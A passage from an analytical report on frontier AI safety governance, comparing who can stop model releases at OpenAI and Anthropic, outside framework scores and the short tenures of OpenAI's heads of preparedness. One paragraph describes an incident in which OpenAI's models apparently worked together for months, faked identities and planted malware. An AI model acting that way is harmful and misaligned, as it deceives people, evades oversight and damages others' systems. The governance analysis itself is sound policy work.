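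Version 2 of the framework, published seven months later, doesn't repeat the power to delay. Under Appendix B, the committee can review decisions and require reports, while the board can reverse decisions. This doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI withdrew the earlier promise. But a power to reverse is less useful than a power to delay if the board learns of a problem after the launch, when attackers may already have used the model. Appendix B also doesn't require the committee to approve a release beforehand, so the launch goes ahead if the directors do nothing.

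Whether the directors on the committee act depends on what they hear. OpenAI's plan was for company leadership to brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, so directors would learn about a model largely from the people whose decision they were reviewing. The committee was also to have "regular engagement" with representatives of the safety and security teams. For a head of preparedness who has lost an argument with the chief executive, those meetings could be the most valuable part of the rules. But they don't give her the right to go to the committee whenever she thinks it necessary, and OpenAI didn't promise that the chief executive would be out of the room.

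The committee's control over the rules is also uncertain. In 2024 OpenAI said it would write an integrated framework with clear criteria for launching a model, and that the SSC would approve it. Under version 2, the SAG reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and makes a recommendation, which goes to the leadership through the standard process. The committee may have approved version 2, but the text doesn't require its approval for the next version. A chief executive can therefore change an inconvenient rule unless the board steps in.

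### The documents of 2026

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, did not change who decides. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, and the new document refers readers back to Appendix B for details of who governs deployment.

Some of the new wording is firmer. If the residual risk exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI will not deploy the model without further measures that sufficiently minimize that risk. The company also has to document why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, drawing on the SAG's recommendations. But the document doesn't say who judges what is acceptable, so the answer is presumably in Appendix B. The board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary also oversees these risks for European purposes.

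The head of preparedness has the right to propose changes to this document, as do several others, including the general counsel, the chief information security officer and the SAG. OpenAI's lawyers run the process, and important changes go to the SSC, now a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the company's nonprofit parent. None of these documents gives the head of preparedness any other right by name.

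In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the Preparedness Framework again before any of its models reached a Critical level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on version 2, noted that the company had not yet specified its responses to Critical thresholds. The framework only required OpenAI to halt further development until it had decided what safeguards would be good enough. OpenAI still hadn't specified its responses in August 2026, when it found that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating for Astra.

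An instruction to halt gives a safety officer about as much power as a written rule can, but much less when the condition for restarting has not been written and the chief executive has the final say on it. On 18 August OpenAI promised an approach that would build on the framework and extend beyond it. Axios reported that most of the document being rewritten dated from 2023. Two weeks later OpenAI rated Astra as Critical under the existing framework and described the safeguards it required in the same announcement.

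Version 2 still appears to be the latest published text as of early December 2026, but OpenAI has described parts of what may replace it. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI's long-term aim is a safety case, a full evidence-based argument about risk like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries, and it is working on a framework to make this a rule. Whoever had to accept the safety case would control training as well as release, so who that person is would matter as much as the quality of the argument.

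OpenAI's November account of its process says the SAG "may" review the evidence for each covered deployment, while Appendix B of version 2 makes that review one of the group's responsibilities. The softer wording could be loose drafting in a document for the public. There is no sign so far that the chief executive no longer makes the final decision.

### How the rules fare on the five tests

The SAG advises OpenAI's leadership, which also chooses its members and chair. Members serve one-year terms, which the framework justifies as a way to bring in fresh perspectives while allowing reappointment for continuity. The short terms also let a chief executive who tires of an adviser's objections wait for the term to end instead of dismissing the adviser. The rules don't cover how OpenAI appoints or removes the head of preparedness. Members of the SSC are better protected because they are directors,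 whom a chief executive can't simply dismiss.

The SAG reports to OpenAI's leadership, and version 2 does not give the head of preparedness a reporting line to the board. The closest thing to one was the monthly report in the 2023 version.

The SAG's main strength is its access to information. It receives both reports on a model, can ask for deeper testing and can get an independent expert's opinion on the evidence. According to the economic models, its influence should come from this information. But the leadership is responsible for providing the framework's resources, so it also controls how much the SAG can find out.

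OpenAI's leadership can overrule a "no" from the SAG, and version 2 doesn't require them to notify the board when they do. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments but doesn't promise to include the SAG's recommendation, so an accurate public explanation could still omit that the company's own experts had objected.

You can't tell from the rules whether OpenAI's leadership has ever overruled the SAG, but the company must document the group's decisions and reasoning, and those records would show it. Employees may also request a summary of the test results and of the SAG's recommendation, subject to limits for highly sensitive information. A chief executive who overrules the group therefore has to expect that his own researchers can find out, including some he may need to keep.

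## What other companies' written rules say, and how assessors score them

Anthropic's rules give its safety officer a share in the final decision, which at OpenAI belongs to the chief executive alone unless delegated. Under Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), internal experts write a Risk Report on how dangerous its models are and how well its safeguards work. The report goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who "make the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any development or release plans that follow from it.

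The natural reading is that both must agree, which would give the RSO a veto, but the policy has no procedure for a disagreement between them. Under a footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company would follow the judgement of either the RSO or the chief executive where rules were ambiguous. Version 3.4 drops the footnote and lists interpretation among the RSO's duties, so an RSO could rule that joint approval requires both to agree. The chief executive might then replace the RSO. The policy describes the officer only as "a designated member of staff" and has no rule about who appoints or dismisses them.

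### What the RSO approves

The RSO approves "relevant" development and deployment decisions, reviews major contracts, proposes changes to the policy, receives reports of violations and oversees how the company carries out the policy, including whether the work gets enough resources. At OpenAI, resourcing is up to the leadership.

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, so it can launch several models between reports. If one of them is significantly more capable than any model whose risks Anthropic has already analysed in public, Anthropic has to publish an analysis of that model too. But the approval procedure covers Risk Reports, and the policy doesn't set out equivalent steps for these extra analyses. The RSO's general duty to approve relevant releases presumably fills the gap, though Anthropic doesn't define "relevant".

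Version 2.2 tied the procedure more closely to individual models. When a model needed stronger protections, staff wrote a report on whether the safeguards were good enough, and the chief executive and RSO decided whether to go ahead. They then had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose outside trustees elect members of the board, "before moving forward". Under version 3.4 they inform both bodies "promptly" after approving a Risk Report, so a director who objects could learn of the decision too late to affect it.

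The job description has also become narrower. The RSO used to be responsible for "reducing catastrophic risk", mainly through the policy, and is now responsible for implementing the policy. Under version 2.2 the RSO could order a full assessment of a model that hadn't met the usual criteria for one. That power disappeared along with the old testing schedule. The RSO also had a personal duty to alert the board to serious violations, a duty that now belongs to the company as a whole.

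### The pause commitment

The biggest change in version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, was to what happens when safeguards aren't ready. Under version 2.2, the chief executive and RSO could approve temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance as the required ones. If no such measures existed, Anthropic would withdraw the model from customers or, if the problem was security, delete the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned). It would also pause the training of equally capable models until security was good enough.

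Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause. In version 3.4, Anthropic still promises to delay, but only in two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. In one, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. In the other, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic will then delay until it matches them. Neither situation looks likely, because several companies are close together and some publish no framework. Anthropic can still pause voluntarily, as it did in late 2026 when it put off training its next model.

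Anthropic's earlier pledge was less absolute than many accounts suggested. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes a commitment to pause if adequate safeguards weren't in place before the next capability level. But a footnote in version 2.2 of the policy let Anthropic lower its requirements if another developer reached a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

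Anthropic (2026), explaining the rewrite, argued that fixed thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. It supported a laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish. Anthropic also doubted that a single company could meet the requirements for the most dangerous models. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND that called the highest standard of security for model weights "currently not possible".

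These are good reasons to doubt that a company can write a precise rule years in advance. But in the same explanation, Anthropic says the old policy worked as a "forcing function", because requiring certain safeguards before a model could launch pushed staff to develop them faster. An RSO under version 2.2 could tell the chief executive that a launch would break a published rule. Under version 3.4, the RSO more often has to argue that the risks outweigh the benefits, and the chief executive may reasonably disagree. Anthropic describes the new policy's public safety goals as "not hard commitments".

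### What the board, the trust and the staff can do

Version 3 also gave the board and the LTBT a veto each in some cases. Anthropic may think that AI in general poses a high risk but want to go ahead because its own models add little to the risk that rivals already create. If that argument plays "a major role" in the decision, the board and the LTBT must both explicitly approve the Risk Report. OpenAI's framework has a similar provision for reacting to rivals but leaves the decision with its leadership. Anthropic's policy doesn't assign the board or the trust to judge whether the argument played a major role, so that probably falls to the chief executive and the RSO, who could avoid the vote by resting their case on something else.

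The LTBT gained three more powers in April 2026. According to Anthropic (2026), version 3.2 of the policy lets the trust request an external review of a Risk Report, requires its approval of the reviewers, and entitles it to regular briefings. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or a close personal relationship with anyone who works there. They see a version of the report with almost nothing removed, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days.

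The right to request a review is useful because the trustees don't have to persuade the chief executive first, but it only entitles them to information. thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust hadn't requested a review by the time of the August 2026 report, and thought it should at least do so next time. Trustees may see no need to request one when the company has already invited a reviewer, as Anthropic did.

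Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to its policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This protects the rules better than OpenAI's procedure, which doesn't require the board's approval. But it didn't prevent the rewrite of February 2026, and the policy gives the trust no right to block changes.

Anthropic's staff can report suspected violations anonymously or under their own names. They can choose among several recipients, including the RSO and at least one executive who doesn't report to the RSO. If the complaint is about the RSO, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, substantiated or not, and prompt notice of any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk. Anthropic promises to protect staff from retaliation and not to use non-disparagement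 agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public.

The procedure has no matching rule for complaints about the chief executive. An employee who believed the chief executive had pressured the RSO into approving a model could report it, but the policy doesn't guarantee that a director would receive the report. The board would get the quarterly update, possibly after the launch.

Employees also need information before they can object. Since July 2026, Anthropic has had to show the complete Risk Report to at least 200 employees. Previously, it had to show it to all staff with regular security clearance. The others now get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic said it made the change because some of the material is sensitive and the company has grown. Having 200 informed employees still makes it considerably harder for an executive to quietly ignore the evidence.

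### When the officer is a founder or runs research

The policy does not prevent a founder or research executive from serving as RSO. In 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer.

Someone in that position has advantages over an outside hire. A founder is harder to dismiss, and a chief executive may find a founder's resignation harder to ignore. A chief scientist also has influence from knowing the company's models well.

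The conflict of interest is also larger. Anthropic raised money in 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, so a founder with a hypothetical 1% stake would hold almost $10 billion in shares. That gives the founder a strong financial reason to judge risks by the company's threshold for delay, which was far higher than society's in the earlier example. Research executives serving as RSO would also be approving the work of teams whose success they are responsible for.

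Kaplan's public comments show how closely the two roles can fit together. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* repeated his remark to Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He may have been right, but an RSO is most useful when competition means the company would lose a lot by stopping, and an officer who shares the chief executive's view of competition will seldom see a reason to use the veto. A founder can be willing to resist the chief executive and still not be independent of the company's interests.

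### METR's review of the August risk report

Outside reviewers have found fault with two of the assessments that the chief executive and the RSO are supposed to approve. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company's report didn't adequately support this conclusion. By May, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

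The next assessment, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out in August. In it, Anthropic acknowledged that AI was significantly speeding up its research but didn't yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

A doubling of the rate of progress matters because it is part of one of Anthropic's capability thresholds. A model crosses the threshold for automated research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold also applies if Anthropic observes or expects "dramatic acceleration". This means two years' normal progress in one year, plausibly in large part because of AI and in a way that seems likely to speed up further. For example, if better algorithms and more computing power normally make training nine times as effective each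 year, progress at double the rate would make it 81 times as effective (9 × 9), not 18 times.

METR spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times the previous rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI. METR compared the pace with an earlier period, while Anthropic had compared it in August with an imagined present without AI, so the two quantities are not quite the same. METR also had data on newer models.

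But METR also judged the August report on the models available at the time. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, concluded that Anthropic had understated the acceleration and that the July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though it agreed that their risk of catastrophe was low. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in a comment quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, saying that, from her reading of the investigation and the policy, the threshold for dramatic acceleration appeared to have been crossed. Five days after METR published its review, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

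An estimate of 1.9 against a threshold of 2 leaves plenty of room for judgement, which the rules assign to insiders. The RSO interprets the policy and, with the chief executive, proposes changes to it. Anthropic had revised this threshold in July because it was hard to apply. Insiders also help decide whether the company must undergo external review, which becomes compulsory when Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the threshold and the public report omits information that matters for judging the risk.

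Crossing the threshold doesn't automatically stop anything. Anthropic's plan for this level consists mainly of ambitious security research, comprehensive records of its AI development, tests of its models' behaviour and better ways of testing its own safeguards by attacking them. Version 2.2 of the policy had a similar threshold, measured differently, and required at least a new, stricter level of security for models that reached it.

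METR's criticism is good evidence that a reviewer can embarrass the company. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that in October, Anthropic gave six METR employees access comparable to that of its own risk assessors and let them publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. When METR reviewed the August report, the terms let Anthropic redact any non-public information, though METR could disclose when redactions affected its findings. Anthropic redacted some of the evidence that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. The review also came nearly three months after the report. The delay did little harm in this case because METR agreed that the risk was low, but a safety officer who needed outside support to stop a launch couldn't have waited that long.

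### How SaferAI scored twelve frameworks

Anthropic is unusual in having written down this much about its safety officer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares the frameworks of twelve companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Stelling, Murray and colleagues wrote it for SaferAI, a group that studies how to manage risks from AI.

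The researchers gave 780 scores using 65 criteria, most adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. Within each group, the researchers gave more weight to the criteria they considered more important.

A score of 0% means the framework doesn't mention the subject, 25% that it contains limited information, 50% that it covers the subject moderately well and 75% that it gives substantial detail with minor gaps. The scale also has steps at 10%, 90% and 100%. A promise that the company "will" do something scores higher than a statement that it "may consider" doing it. One researcher scored the governance criteria and another scored the rest. Two more then checked that the scores were consistent across companies.

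Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%. The researchers calculated that a framework matching the highest score already achieved by any company on each criterion would score 54%.

The gap was widest in governance, where the median was 20% and the imaginary framework scored 75%. So good practices exist, but different companies have adopted different ones. Writing down who decides and who can object should be easier than estimating the probability that a model helps someone build a weapon. The researchers suggest that companies could borrow governance arrangements from other industries, while some methods for analysing AI risk don't exist yet. If so, technical difficulty does little to excuse the low governance scores.

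The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%. Anthropic scored 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer. G42, Cohere and Microsoft scored 25% each for mentioning a related role without describing it in detail. Stelling and colleagues did not credit OpenAI with such a role, which fits with its framework not mentioning the head of preparedness. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on involving internal auditors. The researchers also found it generally unclear who has the final decision or a veto over important steps such as pausing development.

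An officer who wants to stop a release also needs a standard to appeal to. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it is willing to accept. Most relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions, so an officer and a chief executive could read the same sentence and reach opposite conclusions.

The study grades companies' documents rather than their conduct. Anthropic's 75% means that the company described the post in substantial detail, not that the RSO has three quarters of the power needed to stop a launch. A company could score well with an impressive document that nobody follows, or badly because its document is short, even if its safety officer is strong. The researchers point out that xAI released its model Grok 4 without a report on its test results, despite having promised to share them.

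They also scored whether a commitment exists, not whether it is well designed, so a company could get credit for a capability threshold set too high to catch anything dangerous. Other evaluators might have scored vague passages differently. The researchers disclosed that SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which came second on governance with 38%. Their benchmark is deliberately demanding, so a score of 18% is better evidence of missing commitments than of reckless behaviour. Anthropic's scores are for version 2.2 of its policy and predate the rewrite.

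### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the *AI Safety Index*. For the July 2026 edition, it gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, including published documents, incidents and answers to a questionnaire. Seven experts then graded the companies on six subjects. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and Meta a D+.

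In its index, the institute recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' ability to override the Safety Advisory Group, which would turn the group's advice into a veto. It recommends that Google DeepMind establish clear decision-making authority and appoint an executive risk officer. The institute could not determine which body inside Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a release independently of the executives. It found no procedure at xAI that links a breached threshold to a decision about release, so xAI's officers may have nothing to enforce.

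| Company | Authority over releases | Governance score, Stelling and colleagues | Governance grade, Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Internal experts assess; chief executive and RSO decide; board and LTBT must also approve if the case rests largely on rivals' risks | 49% | B |
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group recommends; chief executive or delegate decides; board can reverse | 35% | C |
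| Google DeepMind | Unclear whether any body can halt a release independently of executives | 12% | C- |
| Microsoft | Role related to a risk officer, without a detailed description | 25% | Not graded |
| Meta | No risk officer credited; index recommends a way to audit the framework | 15% | D+ |
| xAI | No procedure linking thresholds to release decisions | 16% | F |

Both assessments found that Anthropic and OpenAI have the best frameworks among the companies they both examined, but that even these have serious gaps. Both also found that companies had weakened earlier commitments. The Future of Life Institute lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta among those that had retreated from pledges to pause unilaterally, and urges Anthropic to reverse the change it made in version 3 of its framework. Both assessments found that frameworks often don't make clear who has the authority to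 decide.

This agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. The index grades safety frameworks under the same four headings that SaferAI used, so their methods aren't entirely separate. The institute also has policy goals, and in another part of the index it gives companies credit for endorsing a public statement on superintelligence.

The assessors disagree most about Google DeepMind, which SaferAI placed below xAI on governance and the index placed well above it. The two governance grades measure different things. The index's grade covers a company's legal structure, its whistleblowing policy and how it has treated people who raise concerns. The institute considered Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. A good grade can therefore mean that a safety officer is freer to speak about a release they opposed,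 even if they had no power to stop it.

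## Who has held the safety posts, and for how long

Three people have held the post of head of preparedness at OpenAI since 2023, none of them for a full year. The company's written rules do not protect the holder from dismissal or reassignment.

| Period | Head of preparedness | Length | How the end became public | Next role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By December 2023 to July 2024 | Aleksander Mądry | At least 7 months | News report of an announcement to staff | Research on reasoning |
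| July 2024 to late March 2025 | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | About 8 months | His own LinkedIn post, three weeks later | Intern on a healthcare team, then head of recruiting |
| Late March 2025 to 3 February 2026 | None | About 10 months | Altman announced a new head on X | |
| 3 February to about the end of July 2026 | Dylan Scandinaro | Just under 6 months | News reports in August | Research on self-improving AI |
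| August to early December 2026 | None named | About 4 months so far | | |

The lengths are approximate because OpenAI hasn't published most of the dates. Mądry's is a minimum, counted from the month OpenAI published the first version of its framework. On these figures, nobody held the title for about 14 of the 36 months to December 2026.

### From Mądry to the Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI has publicised the arrival of a head of preparedness more readily than the departure of one. In July 2024 it told staff that Mądry, an MIT professor who had set up the preparedness team, would take a "bigger role within the research organization". The Information first reported the move, citing a person who had seen the announcement and thought the new role looked much less prominent.

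Mądry had also been an original member of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. The committee switched to outside directors in September 2024, which left no seat for a head of preparedness. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry was at one point the only person in a safety role who had any power. If this one anonymous opinion is right, the post was strongest under Mądry, its first holder.

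According to SiliconANGLE, Candela shared oversight of preparedness with Lilian Weng, then OpenAI's head of safety systems. A more junior colleague, Tejal Patwardhan, managed the daily work. Weng left in November 2024. In April 2025 Candela wrote on LinkedIn that he had become an intern three weeks earlier and was writing code again after many years in management. The internship lasted three months, and OpenAI's *Careers at the Frontier* then introduced him as head of recruiting.

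OpenAI didn't replace Candela. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the company had consolidated "all governance" under the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), chaired by Sandhini Agarwal, who had worked at OpenAI for five years. The spokesperson said this in effect put her in charge of all governance work, including judgements about which safeguards were necessary. Agarwal had been leading the group for two months, so she took over about a month before Candela moved. By then, several teams shared the testing and safeguards work.

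That made Agarwal OpenAI's most important safety official on catastrophic risk, though under the framework published that same week, her group could only make recommendations. OpenAI did not name the group's other members. Agarwal's one-year term would have ended around February 2026 unless OpenAI renewed it, and she left the company in July, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

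The ten months without a head of preparedness are better evidence of the post's power than any of the tenures. OpenAI kept releasing models during that time, starting with GPT-4.1 about three weeks after Candela moved. It published no safety report for that model, saying it wasn't a frontier model. Since releases continued while the post was empty, they don't depend on the consent of whoever holds it.

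### The reorganisation of 2026

In his announcement of the appointment, quoted by Mint, Altman called Scandinaro "by far the best candidate I have met, anywhere, for this role" and said he looked forward to working with him on changes across the entire company. Scandinaro had spent about nine months on Anthropic's technical staff and, before that, nearly three years as a product manager at Google DeepMind.

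Other parts of the safety organisation were already changing. In February, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had reassigned the team's seven members. OpenAI had created the team in 2024 to promote its stated mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits everyone. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and had left by August.

In July Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, also left. He had held the post for about 20 months after succeeding Weng, more than twice as long as Candela or Scandinaro held the preparedness job. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, who became vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, this was the second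 time in under two years that OpenAI had put safety under a research leader.

Then, in mid-August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team at the end of July and handed its subjects, such as biological and cyber risk, to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI told several outlets that the team still existed and that its three research leaders reported to Jain. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) apologised for the site's original article and said it understood that Scandinaro was no longer head of preparedness and that nothing else about the team had changed. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report by 18 August, when TNW updated its account.

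In both versions, separate senior people are responsible for separate risks, with no head of preparedness above them. The versions differ on whether those people and their staff still form a team, or whether OpenAI has absorbed them into teams with other work to do. Outsiders can't settle that without an organisation chart. For the question of who can stop a release, it matters less than the undisputed fact that Jain is now the person who sees all the catastrophic risks together, and that she also runs the rest of safety.

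OpenAI called Jain "our head of safety" in August, without the "interim" it had used in July, so she may have the job permanently. She also explained the cancelled GPT-6.1 release in September. Under the July arrangement, she reports to Glaese, who is responsible for research as well as safety.

Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI to work on the implications of recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build better AI. OpenAI already treated this as part of preparedness, and had advertised in June for a *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Preparedness*. So he seems to have gone from leading all of preparedness to working on one part of it. He may be the research leader for self-improvement whom OpenAI mentioned, but the company didn't name its three leaders. As of early December, it doesn't appear to have named a new head of preparedness either. Members of the wider safety staff have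 continued to leave. Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, that David Robinson, who led the company's transparency work, had left.

### Should one team own the risk?

Chen's argument for the merger was mostly about timing. He told WIRED that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. A safety team that first sees a model shortly before launch can only ask for a delay, but one that works alongside the researchers can get a safeguard built months earlier, when it takes less work. TNW adds that a central risk team can become a place where people who aren't close to the models file warnings that are then forgotten. Many security departments have spread out their staff for this reason.

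Safety staff inside the research teams should also know more about a model, which would give them more real authority. But working under a manager who is judged on shipping the model can give them more reason to see its launch as acceptable. They then warn the chief executive less often, even though their warnings are better informed. Critics cited by The Next Web similarly argue that a safety team inside research is less independent and has less leverage to delay or block a product.

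Some risks also span more than one specialist's subject. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's models worked together over months, faked identities and planted malicious software. A cybersecurity lead might focus on the malware and a self-improvement lead might focus on the autonomy, and each might reasonably judge their own part tolerable. Someone has to assess the combined risk, and the SAG could do that if the separate leads bring it everything, as could Jain.

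TNW also objects that the new structure makes blame harder to assign. When one named team makes the decision, regulators, reporters and the company's staff know whom to ask about it afterwards. OpenAI hasn't published the names of the people who now decide on each risk. But the company slowed work on Astra in August, after the reorganisation, so the new structure didn't prevent it from holding a model back.

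Putting safety specialists inside the research teams probably improves the safeguards on an ordinary release. A separate team would be worth having for the rare case when the research leadership badly wants to launch. A company could do both by also keeping a small group outside the research teams that collects the evidence and reports to the board.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's post has been steadier. The company promised a Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) in the first version of its policy, in September 2023. According to AI Productivity, co-founder Sam McCandlish held the post until October 2024, when Jared Kaplan took over. If McCandlish took the post when the policy came out, he served about 13 months. Kaplan has served nearly 26 months if he still has the job, and Anthropic does not appear to have announced a successor.

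Part of the difference is that both RSOs are founders, who are harder to move out of a post, and had another senior job at the same time, while OpenAI's heads of preparedness were employees who held the post full-time. A closer match at Anthropic is the head of responsible scaling, a staff position the company was recruiting for when Kaplan took over, but there is no comparable public record of who has held it.

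A long tenure also hasn't meant stable rules. Anthropic has issued seven new versions of its policy since October 2024, including the February 2026 rewrite. OpenAI has had three heads of preparedness but only two versions of its framework. A responsible scaling officer who stays on while helping to rewrite the policy may be secure in the job because he and the chief executive agree.

Google DeepMind has no tenure to compare. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute recommended that the company appoint an executive risk officer, which implies that the institute found nobody in such a post. The company has also had turnover in its leadership. Fortune (2026) reported that its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, stepped down in August.

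### Do short tenures mean weak authority?

Short tenures could cause weak authority as well as result from it. A head of preparedness who expects to last seven months will take part in only a few major launches and has little time to build alliances. By Baker, Gibbons and Murphy's reasoning, a chief executive also has less to gain from respecting the decisions of someone who will soon leave.

However, turnover at OpenAI has been high nearly everywhere. Twelve executives left in roughly the first eight months of 2026, according to a Business Insider count cited by TNW. Of four senior women hired for business roles about two years earlier, only the chief financial officer was still in her original job by August, according to Fortune (2026). Even the chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, lasted only eight months, so a short tenure in a safety post doesn't by itself show that OpenAI doesn't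 care about safety. One source told Axios that the company was clearing out underperforming leaders. Some staff took the repeated reshuffles as a sign of instability, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026).

Burnout is a plausible reason to give up a job that Altman advertised as stressful. It fits Candela's move to an internship better than Scandinaro's to a narrower subject that TNW thought was probably harder. A tight job market explains why Scandinaro was available after nine months at Anthropic, but it doesn't explain why the post keeps falling vacant, because none of its three holders left OpenAI when they gave it up. Two business executives, Fidji Simo and Kate Rouch, gave up their roles for health reasons, so a departure may have nothing to do with power.

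A short tenure may also mean that the officer had too much authority rather than too little, since a chief executive has no need to move an officer he can safely ignore. The former employee's remark about Mądry would fit this reading, although no public evidence connects Mądry's reassignment to a dispute over a model.

The vacancies are harder to explain away. OpenAI named Dresser's replacement as she left. It advertised for a head of preparedness about nine months after Candela moved, and burnout can't account for a job that nobody is doing. The most charitable explanation is that the company thought the SAG had made the post unnecessary. Even then, it follows that the head of preparedness was not essential to a release. (Silicon Valley Bank also went for months without a chief risk officer before it failed in 2023.)

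Three tenures are too few to support a statistical conclusion. If, for illustration, 40% of comparable posts at AI companies changed hands within nine months, three short tenures in a row would happen by chance about 6% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4), and in an industry with dozens of such posts, a few would have that record. A fair comparison would need the tenures of research leaders at the same level, including those still in their jobs, because counting only people who have left makes tenures in every post look shorter than they are. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that about 16 of some 30 people working on the safety of highly advanced AI remained that August, but this figure means little without the departure rate for other teams.

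OpenAI's own records would be the most useful evidence. If the SAG or the head of preparedness had objected to a launch in the weeks before each move, and the chief executive had asked for the move, weak authority would be the natural explanation. If the officers had requested the moves themselves, with no dispute beforehand, that would suggest burnout or a change of interests. If the heads of other research teams changed at the same times, it was probably an ordinary reshuffle. It would also help to know whether the preparedness staff and their share of computing power shrank after each change, since a company can replace the head of preparedness without weakening the position.

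## Disputes in which safety staff were overruled or resigned

OpenAI hasn't published its records of who objected to which launch, but some disputes have become public through resignations, leaks and a trial. Safety staff lost them in different ways. A chief executive can overrule safety staff by hearing their objection and going ahead anyway, or bypass them by making the decision without them. He can also deny them the computing power or time they need to find a problem. Other people leave over other issues, such as what the company lets them publish.

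In the best-known disputes, safety staff mostly lost before they had the evidence or the opportunity to object to a release. Nobody has reported that a head of preparedness in these cases advised against a release and was overruled.

| Case | Power of the people who lost or objected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 features and a test in India, 2022 | A joint board had to approve them first | Bypassed |
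| GPT-4 Turbo, 2023 | Same joint board | Bypassed |
| Superalignment team, 2023–24 | Could ask leaders for computing power | Starved of resources |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Could test the model and report the results | Starved of time |
| Miles Brundage, October 2024 | Could advise | Left for other reasons |
| Shorter testing, April 2025 | Could test; no reported say over the launch date | Starved of time |
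| Ryan Beiermeister, January 2026 | Could advise on product policy | Apparently overruled; reason for dismissal disputed |

### Going around the Deployment Safety Board

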